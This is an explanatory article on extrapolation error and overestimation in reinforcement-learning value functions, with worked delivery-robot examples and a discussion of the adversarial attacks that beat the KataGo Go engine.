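# Extrapolation error of learned value functions in states absent from the training data

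## Value functions, training data and two-player games

A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation, and many game-playing and control systems learn one from data. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available engine for the board game Go. In the games KataGo lost, its network typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacking program captured a large ring of its stones. The attacking program was a poor player by ordinary standards and lost to human amateurs. KataGo's developer has since added positions of this kind to the training data, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a retrained attacker that still won 56% of its games against a later version.

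The terms for describing such a mistake come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act.

### States, policies and values

A state is the situation an agent is in, which in Go is roughly the board position and whose turn it is. An action is a choice open to the agent in that state, and a policy is its rule for choosing. Levine, Kumar and colleagues define a policy in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) as a probability distribution over actions given the state, written π(a|s), so an agent may act partly at random. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward.

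The agent's aim is a large total of rewards over time, which can mean accepting a poor reward now. That total is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. In Go, only who wins matters, so every reward before the last is zero and γ can be 1.

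The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent follows a given policy from state s onward. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s, even if the policy would have chosen a different one, and follows the policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy, so the same state can have a high value under a careful driver's policy and a low value under a reckless driver's.

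Values at neighbouring states constrain each other, because the return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from wherever the agent lands. The Bellman equation expresses this in two lines:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (the average of V(s′) over the states s′ that may come next)

Take a delivery robot with three states: depot, bridge and door. At the door it hands over the parcel, earns 20, and the episode ends. On the bridge it can only drive on, which costs 1 in energy, and with probability 0.2 it slips and the episode ends there. At the depot it has a choice. It can drive to the bridge, again at a cost of 1, or pass the parcel to a courier for a certain 10, which also ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the values follow from the end backwards:

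- V(door) = 20
- V(bridge) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0) = 13.4
- Q(depot, drive) = −1 + 0.9 × 13.4 = 11.06
- Q(depot, courier) = 10

For a robot that tosses a coin at the depot, V(depot) is 10.53, the average of the last two numbers. For one that always drives, it is 11.06, the highest value any policy achieves. Under the best possible policy, the value of a state is the largest Q-value available in it, so a maximum replaces the average over actions in the first line. Q-learning, a standard family of algorithms, is based on this version of the equation. It learns Q-values and takes the action with the highest one.

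### Two kinds of training target

The arithmetic above used the probability of slipping, which is seldom available to a learner, so it learns from episodes instead. Suppose the robot always drives, and its current value estimates are 8 for the depot, 5 for the bridge and 12 for the door. In one episode it crosses safely and delivers, collecting rewards of −1, −1 and 20. What number should the depot's estimate now move towards?

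The learner can wait until the episode ends and add up the discounted rewards, which gives −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 20 = 14.3. This sum is an outcome target, which textbooks call a Monte Carlo target. Or the learner can take only the first reward and use its current estimate of the bridge's value in place of the later rewards, which gives −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate is called bootstrapping.

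| State | True value (always drive) | Current estimate | Outcome target | Bootstrapped target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 11.06 | 8 | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| Bridge | 13.4 | 5 | 17 | 9.8 |
| Door | 20 | 12 | 20 | 20 |

A learner normally moves its estimate only part of the way toward the target. With a step size of one tenth, the outcome target from a delivery raises the depot's estimated value from 8 to 8.63, while the bootstrapped target from the same delivery lowers it to 7.55.

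The outcome target of 14.3 is too high because this robot happened not to slip. Over many episodes, four in five end in a return of 14.3 and one in five in −1.9, so the average is 11.06, the true value. The bootstrapped target of 3.5 is too low because the estimate for the bridge is too low, and repeating the drive from depot to bridge will not help until that estimate improves. According to Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, outcome targets are unbiased but can vary widely, whereas bootstrapped targets vary less but are biased whenever the current estimates are wrong. With a correct estimate for the bridge, the bootstrapped target for the depot would be 11.06 every time, whether or not the robot slipped.

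Bootstrapping also has practical advantages, since it can use a single recorded step without the rest of the episode and can evaluate a policy other than the one that produced the data. A recorded outcome reflects the policy that was acting at the time, but a bootstrapped target for Q can contain the Q-value of whatever action a new policy would take next, or of the action that currently has the highest estimated value. This matters in offline reinforcement learning, which Levine and colleagues define as learning a policy from a dataset collected once, with no chance to gather more.

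### From a table to a network

A table with one entry per state works for three states but quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Bista calculates that a modest robot with six state variables, each divided into 20 steps, and five possible actions would need a table with 320 million entries. Go has around 10¹⁷² states. Engines therefore replace the table with a neural network, a formula with adjustable weights that takes a description of the state and outputs a number. All states share the same weights, so fitting the network to one position also changes its output for others. Engines need this because most positions in a new game of Go have never occurred before, and a table would have no learned values for them.

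Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make the outputs match the targets. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) give the usual objective, the mean square value error:

error(θ) = Σ d(s) · [V(s) − V̂(s; θ)]²

The sum runs over states, V̂(s; θ) is the network's output, and d(s) is the fraction of time steps the agent spends in state s. In practice, V(s) is unknown, so one of the two kinds of target replaces it. The weight d(s) comes from how often each state appears in the training data.

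Suppose one state accounts for 1% of the data, giving it a weight of 0.01, and the network is off by 10 there. This adds 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the error. Being off by 1 in all the remaining states adds 0.99. If the network's capacity is limited, removing the small common error therefore helps about as much as removing the large rare one. A state that never occurs in the data has weight zero, so mistakes there add nothing to the training error.

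A value network returns a number for any input of the right shape, including states absent from its training data. The output does not show whether the training data included similar states. Extrapolation error is the error in value estimates for states or actions that appear rarely or never in the data.

The weights d(s) also depend on behaviour. Levine and colleagues refer to the state visitation frequency of a policy, which changes when the policy changes. A network's average error may therefore be small over the states one policy visits and large over the states another visits. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves also affect which states are visited.

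### Values when there is an opponent

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The value of a position depends on what both sides do, and game theory defines it by assuming that both play as well as possible. A finished game is worth its result. Any other position is worth as much as the best position for Black that Black can move to if it is Black's turn, or the worst position for Black that White can move to if it is White's turn. Working backwards from the end of the game through every line of play gives each position its minimax value.

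Suppose Black can play left or right, White replies, and the game ends. After left, White's two replies lead to a 9-point win for Black or a 3-point loss. After right, they lead to a 2-point win or a 3-point win. If White replies well, Black loses by 3 after left and wins by 2 after right. So Black should play right, and the minimax value is +2. When both sides play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

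If White instead replies at random, left averages +3 and right +2.5, so a value function that Black learns from these games will rank left first. That ranking is correct for the opponent in the data, but against a good White, choosing left leaves Black 5 points worse off, losing by 3 instead of winning by 2. Wang and colleagues call this difference exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent gets above the minimax value.

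Go has far too many positions for anyone to complete the backward calculation, so engines approximate it with a learned value function and a limited look-ahead.

KataGo trains on games it plays against itself, known as self-play. Its network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The value head learns to predict who won the self-play game. This is the simplest form of outcome target, with γ = 1 and no reward before the end of the game. The fit is weighted mostly toward positions that arise when KataGo plays itself.

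Before each move the engine also runs a tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of possible moves, guided by the policy head and its evaluations so far, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, gets an estimate from the value head, and uses the estimate to update the evaluation of every position along the line. The search repeats this process many times. Each pass is called a visit, and search effort is usually measured by the number of visits. If a line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result. Otherwise it relies on the value head, so with more visits the search uses learned estimates of positions further ahead, but it still depends on those estimates.

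### Capture in Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board.

An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone played into one while the other is open has no liberty of its own and captures nothing. A group that cannot make two eyes, connect to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it will usually die, even if it has many liberties. When two neighbouring groups are both in that condition, the one that runs out of liberties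 first is normally lost, so players count liberties to predict which group that will be.

The same rules apply to a cyclic group, which is a group that closes into a ring. It surrounds some enemy stones and is surrounded by others. Wang and colleagues follow one game in which KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10 and later built such a ring in the upper left. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might have found. After move 189 nothing could save the ring, though play continued for another 109 moves.

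Just before that move, a confident estimate would have been correct as a minimax value, because Black could still win with best play, but badly wrong as a forecast of how KataGo would play against this opponent. From move 189 on, a confident estimate would have been wrong in both senses.

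## What extrapolation error is

The term "extrapolation error" comes from offline reinforcement learning, where it first meant something narrower than error at any unfamiliar state or action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) defined it as the error that enters value learning when the dataset does not match the states and actions the current policy would visit. The error arises when training computes a bootstrapped target for Q(s, a). This target contains the estimate Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. If the dataset has no example of a′ in s′, no recorded reward has ever corrected that estimate.

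They name three causes:

- Absent data. If a state-action pair is missing, its estimate depends on whatever similar data exists and on how the network generalises from it. With nothing similar nearby, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.
- Model bias. The learner averages over the next states in the dataset because it cannot average over the true probabilities. In an environment with chance in it, a finite record gets the proportions somewhat wrong.
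- Training mismatch. Pairs that are common in the data count for more in training, and a new policy may favour rare ones. Reweighting the data towards the new policy's choices helps only if the data contains those choices.

### The error in a table

To get exact results, Fujimoto and colleagues replace the network with a table that has one entry per state-action pair. They then treat the dataset, which they call the batch, as an environment in its own right. It has the same states and actions as the real one, but its transition probabilities are the recorded frequencies:

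p̂(s′|s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the batch contains action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is how many of those led to s′. If the batch never contains a in s, taking a there in the substitute environment ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the initial value of Q(s, a). Q-learning on the batch converges to the optimal values of the substitute environment, which may differ from those of the real one.

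For a given policy, the extrapolation error is the true value minus the batch value, so a negative error means that the batch value is too high:

error(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)

Writing out both values with the Bellman equation gives a recursive form:

error(s, a) = Σ [p(s′|s, a) − p̂(s′|s, a)] · [r + γV̂(s′)] + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) · error(s′)

Both sums run over next states, V̂ is the batch value of a state, and error(s′) is the average error over the actions the policy takes in s′. The sum on the left measures how much the batch's transition probabilities for the action differ from the true ones, weighted by what each next state appears to be worth. The sum on the right carries back errors from later states.

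Suppose the delivery robot has the same rewards, discount factor and true slip rate of 0.2 as before, but it drove in all ten logged runs and slipped in one, so the recorded slip rate is 0.1. Suppose the courier entry in the table started at 15.

| State and action | True value | Batch value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, hand over | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Bridge, drive on | 13.4 | 15.2 | −1.8 |
| Depot, drive | 11.06 | 12.68 | −1.62 |
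| Depot, courier | 10 | 15 | −5 |

On the bridge, the door contributes (0.8 − 0.9) × (−1 + 0.9 × 20) = −1.7 to the error and slipping contributes (0.2 − 0.1) × (−1) = −0.1, for a total of −1.8. Driving from the depot always leads to the bridge, both in the log and in reality, so the depot's only error is the one carried back from the bridge, 0.9 × (−1.8) = −1.62. The courier's error is the difference between an arbitrary starting number and the true payment.

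A robot that acts on this table compares 15 with 12.68 and calls the courier. It receives 10, but driving would have earned 11.06 on average. Further training on the same log cannot correct the courier entry, because the log contains no courier runs.

If the bridge is never slippery, a single recorded delivery gives the exact values of driving: 20 at the door, 17 on the bridge and 14.3 at the depot. Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy batch-constrained if the batch contains every action the policy takes in every state it reaches. They prove, more generally, that in a deterministic environment a policy's extrapolation error is zero for all reward functions if and only if the policy is batch-constrained.

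The "if" half holds because one example of a deterministic step shows where it always leads. The recorded and true probabilities therefore agree along the policy's whole path, and both sums are zero. The "only if" half depends on "for all reward functions". A courier entry that started at 10 would be correct by luck, but some other payment would make it wrong. With a starting value of 15, the courier still looks better than driving, which is valued at 14.3, so the robot leaves the batch and its estimate is off by 5.

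If the log consists of complete episodes and includes the starting state, at least one batch-constrained policy exists. The theorem guarantees that the value estimate for such a policy is accurate, but not that the policy is good. If the log contains only terrible driving, for example, the estimates are exact but the policy still drives terribly. When outcomes are random, the guarantee requires the recorded frequencies to equal the true probabilities, which may take infinitely many samples. Fujimoto and colleagues designed an algorithm, BCQ, to keep the learner close to recorded actions.

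A table leaves a missing entry at its starting value, whereas a method that generalises fills it in from other entries. The supplement to "Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" gives an example with two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The batch contains only optimal behaviour, which is a₁ in s₀, then a₀ in s₁, then back to s₀. The learner estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action in similar states. With γ = 0.9, it correctly values the two recorded pairs at about 5.26 and 4.74. But it has only one example of each action, so it assigns 5.26 to a₁ and 4.74 to a₀ in both states. It therefore always chooses a₁, which earns nothing in s₁, so its policy is wrong even though it valued all the recorded behaviour correctly.

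### Two agents learning from the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues then measured how much extrapolation error harms learning with neural networks. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward, and DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions with high estimates. Hopper's actions are continuous, so no dataset can contain all of them. In each of three experiments, a DDPG agent learned from up to a million steps that another DDPG agent had collected, and acted in the environment only to be scored.

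In the final buffer experiment, an agent trained for a million steps with strong Gaussian noise (scale 0.5) added to its actions to widen coverage. A new agent then trained on all the data it had collected. In the concurrent experiment, two agents trained side by side for a million steps. Only one acted, with weaker noise (scale 0.1), and both learned from the same growing store of data. In the imitation experiment, a new agent learned from a million steps collected by an already trained expert. The experts were the best five of 15 training runs.

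The researchers ran five random seeds and scored the agents every 5,000 steps, over ten episodes without noise. To check the value estimates, they sampled 100 state-action pairs from the data, ran the agent's current policy from each one, and compared the returns with the estimates.

The agent that had not collected the data did much worse in all three experiments. In the final buffer experiment, its value estimates were highly unstable despite the varied data. In the imitation experiment, it soon abandoned the expert's actions for others with higher estimates. Its values diverged, and it failed to learn the task. In the concurrent experiment, it fell well short of its partner in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while its partner's stayed stable.

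The concurrent result rules out several simpler explanations. The data was good enough to learn from, since one agent did learn from it, and both agents used the same algorithm. They differed in their random starting weights and in which of them chose the actions. When the acting agent overestimates an action, it tends to try it, and the disappointing result goes into the data. The other agent overestimates different actions, which the data may never include.

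An agent can learn from data it did not collect when the data covers enough situations. On two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps of random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to the tasks having few enough situations for random behaviour to cover.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games with tighter controls. Both agents received identical training examples in the same order, but the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. The two networks gave similar values to the active agent's preferred actions, but their values for other actions were less closely related. On average, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states.

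In another version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on that play. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, so the failure does not depend on the agents starting with different weights.

### Generalisation error, sampling noise and overestimation

Generalisation error usually means error on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* that two image classifiers trained on the same photographs from different random starts typically end up about equally accurate. The paired agents above did not. A classifier's predictions don't affect which photographs it receives next, whereas an agent's value estimates determine which actions it takes and so which estimates it will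 rely on.

Overfitting does not account for the failures either. Levine and colleagues describe offline training on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The return rose and then fell sharply during training, as it might with overfitting, but larger datasets generally did not prevent the fall. More data from the same behaviour may add many examples of the same actions and hardly any of others.

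Sampling noise shrinks with more data of the same kind. In the robot's table, the error of −1.8 on the bridge is sampling noise, so a log of several thousand runs would nearly remove it, but the courier's error of −5 would remain. The 2019 definition covers both errors because it includes model bias among the causes of extrapolation error, which makes the term broader than its name suggests. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with the same first author, confines the term to unseen or rare actions. It also reports extrapolation error in online learning, where sudden jumps in the value estimates coincided with dips in reward. Unlike an offline agent, an online agent eventually gets feedback on such estimates.

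Extrapolation error can have either sign. An agent ignores an unfamiliar action that it underestimates and takes one that it overestimates, so choosing the highest estimate turns scattered errors into a bias towards overestimation. Removing this bias does not remove the underlying error. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on the active agent's bootstrapped targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. The copied agent also collapsed when it learned from actual returns, without bootstrapping. A policy needs the right ranking of actions, and the ranking can be wrong even if the values are not inflated overall.

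### Unseen actions and unseen states

All the errors in the robot's table are for states in the log. Levine and colleagues explain that this is true of offline training in general, because standard methods evaluate the Q-function during training only at states from the dataset, so only the action can be unfamiliar. This assumes that each recorded next state also appears in the data as a starting state, which complete episodes ensure. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the finished policy acts and visits different states from the policy that collected the data.

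*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the problems of out-of-distribution (OOD) actions and states separately, where OOD means outside what the data covers. An OOD action is one that the data-collecting policy would never take in a particular recorded state. The OOD state problem arises when the learned policy can reach a state that has zero density in the dataset. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) adds that whether an action is OOD depends on the state. A driving log may contain many sharp left turns at junctions but none on a motorway, so a sharp left on the motorway is OOD.

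Mao and colleagues list three ways an agent can reach an unseen state. The policy may take an unseen action that leads there. The agent may get there by chance, either because it starts in an unusual state or because a familiar action has an unlikely result. Or something external, such as wind or a person, may push the agent there. Training has not shaped the policy's behaviour in such a state, so its next action may take the agent further from the data.

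Such drift can do harm even without a value function. Levine and colleagues cite a result about a policy that copies correct actions and errs with probability ε in states like those in its data. Over an episode of H steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where more mistakes follow. If the policy can also train on correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1.

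Chen and colleagues found the same kind of drift when they repeated the paired-agent experiment on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. In a simple maze, the successful active agent's final route ran through places visited a median of 650 times in the training data. A second agent, trained on the same examples in the same order, never reached the goal, and its route ran through places visited a median of 37 times. Letting such agents collect about 10% of their training data themselves was generally enough to restore performance across the tasks. These results are less direct evidence about value functions, because an inaccurate model of the environment can also lead to a bad policy.

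A game opponent can deliberately bring about unseen states. For a Go engine, the opponent's replies are part of the environment, and the batch's transition probabilities describe how past opponents replied. Even if the engine plays only moves in its data, a new opponent can give a reply that the data lacks, and the zero-error theorem then no longer applies. In the small game where Black plays left, White's first reply leads to a 9-point win for Black and the second to a 3-point loss. If every recorded White chose the first reply, the batch value of left is 9, but a new White can choose the second and beat Black by 3, even though left is in the batch.

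Researchers disagree about whether "extrapolation error" should cover unseen states as well as unseen actions. Mao and colleagues use the term for actions and treat unseen states separately. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call errors from unseen states "the other kind of extrapolation error". *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) also uses the word "extrapolation" for states. It adds a training term to improve the value function's extrapolation to unseen states, and reports better results than methods that deal only with unseen actions.

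In Go, it makes sense to use the term "extrapolation error" for both unseen actions and unseen states. The rules determine which position follows a move, so the value of an untried move is the value of the position it creates. KataGo's value head evaluates only positions, so an unseen action can cause extrapolation error only by leading to an unseen state.

One reason to name errors on unseen actions and errors on unseen states separately is that they have different effects. In offline Q-learning, the estimate for an unseen action enters the training targets and can make the values of familiar states less accurate. An estimate for a state first met after training can harm only the decisions that use it. Restricting an agent to familiar actions addresses the first error but not always the second, because an opponent can still lead the agent into unfamiliar states.

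The two cases can reasonably share a name because in both, the value estimate is wrong because the data did little to constrain it. The shared name does not mean that evidence about one case applies to the other. The diverging values in Hopper came from repeated bootstrapping through unseen actions, so they give little indication of how far off a Go network will be in a position that its self-play games never reached.

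## How maximisation and bootstrapping turn errors into overestimates

A learner's values can end up far too high even if its initial estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Q-learning takes the largest estimate in the next state as that state's value, which favours estimates with positive errors. It then uses that value in the training targets for earlier states, so the overestimate spreads to them.

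### Choosing the largest estimate

In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) treated each estimate as the true value plus a random error that averages zero. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 in three of the four combinations and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5 even though each estimate on its own is unbiased. This effect is called overestimation bias.

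The bias grows with the number of actions. If n actions have the same true value and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, Thrun and Schwartz show that the maximum is too high on average by:

bias = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

For normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is about 0.56 with two actions, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. The bias is largest when all the actions are equally good. It disappears when the best action is so much better than the rest that no error can make another action look best. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to be small in games, where usually only a few moves are good.

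van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, compares the bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. He tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option of walking away with nothing. Nearly every one-dollar bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule of step sizes reduced this to about $9.60, which is still a large gain from a losing game.

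His remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on separate experiences. It picks the action with the highest value in one set and takes that action's value from the other. Chance errors that make an action look best in the first set don't carry over to the second, so the upward bias disappears, although the result can now be too low. In roulette, the method approached the true values much faster than Q-learning.

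This works because each set contains independent evidence about the chosen action. If an action is absent from the data, neither set contains evidence about it, and two networks may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How the bias builds up

Suppose every state offers ten actions, all rewards are zero and every true value is therefore zero. Each estimate has an independent standard normal error on top of any bias B that it already carries. The maximum is then too high by B + 1.54 on average, and the next backup, meaning the next update of an earlier estimate from a later one, multiplies this by the discount factor:

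new B = γ(B + 1.54)

| Backups at γ = 0.99 | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 96.6 |
| 300 | 144.9 |
| No limit | 152.3 |

The process levels off at 0.99 × 1.54/0.01, or about 152, even though no reward is ever paid. Several assumptions make this a worst case:

- All ten actions are equally good in every state. A clear favourite would reduce the bias or remove it.
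- The errors are independent across actions. If all ten estimates were too high or too low together, taking the maximum would add nothing.
- Every backup meets new errors of the same size. In a table, more data would average the errors out.
- The future is long. If every episode ended within 20 steps at a known value, the bias could reach only about 28.
- Every backup takes a maximum. In a two-player game, the opponent's choice of the minimum pushes the other way.

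Errors accumulate much less when they pass backwards without a maximum. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that along a fixed, deterministic path with a known final value, the error at a state is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state onwards. If these average zero and are nearly independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. With independent errors of standard deviation 1 and γ = 0.99, the typical total levels off at about 7, compared with 152 for the bias.

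Even a much smaller bias can change which action looks best, because discounting leaves only small differences between values far from a goal. Thrun and Schwartz consider a task with five actions per state and a reward of 1 at the end of a 60-step path. In their unfavourable case, Q-learning should fail if the network's errors exceed about ±0.009. When they trained a simulated robot to reach a goal, the values learned with one type of network often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

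### Tracing one unseen action backwards

The delivery robot example shows how an error spreads to states with plenty of data. In this version, the robot drives from a garage to a yard and then to the depot, receiving a reward of −1 for each step. As before, driving on from the depot is worth 11.06 and calling the courier is worth 10, but the log contains no courier calls and the network's estimate for one is 15. All other estimates start out correct.

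1. The learner samples a recorded drive from yard to depot. The largest estimate at the depot is now the courier's 15, so the target for the yard is −1 + 0.9 × 15 = 12.5.
2. Once the yard's estimate has moved to 12.5, the learner samples a drive from garage to yard. The target for the garage is −1 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 10.25.

| State | Correct value | Learned value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 11.06 | 15 | +3.94 |
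| Yard | 8.95 | 12.5 | +3.55 |
| Garage, drive | 7.06 | 10.25 | +3.19 |

Even with thousands of drives from the garage in the log, the estimate would still converge to 10.25. The error can also make the robot choose the worse of two familiar actions. Suppose it can hand the parcel to a colleague at the garage for a certain return of 9. It drives to the depot instead because the estimate for driving is 10.25, then calls the courier there and gets a return of 6.2.

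In a table, the error would grow no further, because the courier's entry stays at 15. In a network, raising the estimates for the yard and the garage may also raise the courier's. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, call this a "vicious loop", in which an overestimate raises the values of nearby inputs, which raises the overestimate again. *SMAC* (2026) adds that where a separate network chooses the actions, the inflated values also train that network to favour the bad unseen action.

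### The deadly triad

Value estimates can also grow without limit when there are no actions to choose between. This can happen when function approximation (such as a network with shared weights) is combined with bootstrapping and off-policy data, meaning data whose mix of states and actions differs from what the evaluated policy would produce. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the deadly triad.

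van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain it with a known example that has two states and a single weight w. The estimated value is w in state 1 and 2w in state 2. State 1 leads to state 2, and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0.

In this example, w starts at 1, γ is 0.99, and training uses only the step from state 1 to state 2. The target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the update raises w. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1.098. This also raises the estimate for state 2 to 2.196, so the new target is 2.17. The gap between estimate and target has grown from 0.98 to about 1.08. Every update multiplies w by 1.098, so after a hundred updates w is about 11,500.

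Removing any part of the triad prevents this:

- With a separate table entry for each state, the estimate for state 2 would stay at 2 and the estimate for state 1 would settle at 1.98. Both would be wrong, but neither would grow.
- With outcome targets, the target for state 1 would be the actual return of 0.
- With on-policy data, the learner would update state 2 several times for each update of state 1, which would pull w back to 0.

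*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) attributes such divergence to bootstrapping methods typically not minimising a fixed objective. The target moves as the weights change. The direction of divergence depends on the starting error, so from w = −1 the estimates would fall without limit. Divergence favours the upward direction only when the update also takes a maximum.

To measure how often this happens, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if the magnitude of any estimate exceeded 100. Ordinary Q-learning did so in 61% of runs. The figure was 94% with targets that bootstrapped after one step and 21% with targets that used ten recorded rewards before bootstrapping.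 A form of Double Q-learning that took its values from a slowly updated copy of the network diverged in about 10% of runs.

The value estimates did not grow without bound in any run. They often climbed above a million and then returned to a plausible range. Runs with unrealistic values usually played worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because the errors had left the ranking of the actions intact. These agents were also collecting new data as they learned, which an offline agent cannot do.

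### Self-excitation

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, worked out when this loop makes a neural network's value estimates diverge. In the process they call self-excitation, training raises an estimate towards its target, but the target rises even more because the two share weights.

Whether this happens depends on how strongly training on one input changes the output at another. For small updates, the neural tangent kernel measures this. It is the inner product of the network's gradients at the two inputs:

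K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to its weights. Let x be a recorded state and action, and let x\* be the next state together with the action that has the highest estimate there. One update with a small step size η changes the gap between target and estimate as follows:

new gap = old gap × [1 + η(γK(x\*, x) − K(x, x))]

The gap shrinks if the update moves the estimate more than the target, and grows if the target moves more, which happens when γK(x\*, x) is larger than K(x, x). In the two-state example, K(x, x) is 1 and K(x\*, x) is 2, so each update multiplies the gap by 1 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 1.098, as before.

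A dataset has many such gaps, and each update affects all of them. Yue and colleagues collect these effects in a matrix:

A = γK(X\*, X) − K(X, X)

X contains all the recorded pairs, and X\* contains the next states with their highest-rated actions. Each eigenvalue of A is the rate at which one pattern of gaps grows or shrinks. The largest eigenvalue is called the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM). If it is positive, at least one pattern grows, and training should diverge.

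As predicted, in runs with different discount factors, a positive SEEM coincided with estimates that eventually passed a million. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the theory also predicts that the inverse of the estimate falls in a straight line, so the estimate should become infinite at a definite step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and correctly forecast that it would collapse at step 605. With Adam, a more common training algorithm, a three-layer network's estimates grew with the cube of training time, as the theory predicted.

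The forecasts apply only after the network's highest-rated actions and the relative sizes of its kernel values have settled. Yue and colleagues observed this settling in all their environments but could not explain it. Their theory does not cover slowly updated target networks, which most practical systems use, or online learning, where new data keeps changing the kernel. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, kept SEEM low in their tests.

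Missing transitions make self-excitation more likely because training never directly corrects the values of many next states. When Yue and colleagues kept only a random 1% of the transitions in standard robot datasets, values diverged under every offline method they tested, including those that keep the policy close to the data.

### Correction by visiting

An online learner can often break the loop by acting on its mistake. If the robot estimates the value of calling the courier at 15, it calls the courier and receives a reward of 10. With a step size of one tenth, 15 calls bring the estimate down to 11.03, just below the value of driving. The robot then goes back to driving, and later backups correct the estimates for the yard and the garage. The estimate for the courier is still too high, but it no longer affects the robot's choice.

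Gulcehre and colleagues point out that online overestimates work as a form of exploration, because they lead the agent to collect the evidence that corrects them. An agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot collect this evidence. Online, underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates, because the agent tries actions that look bad only when it explores.

Visiting states and trying their actions does not fully prevent overestimation. Q-learning in roulette updated every bet 100,000 times and still overvalued them all, because each update took a maximum over estimates that new random outcomes kept noisy. The Atari agents that showed soft divergence were also learning online.

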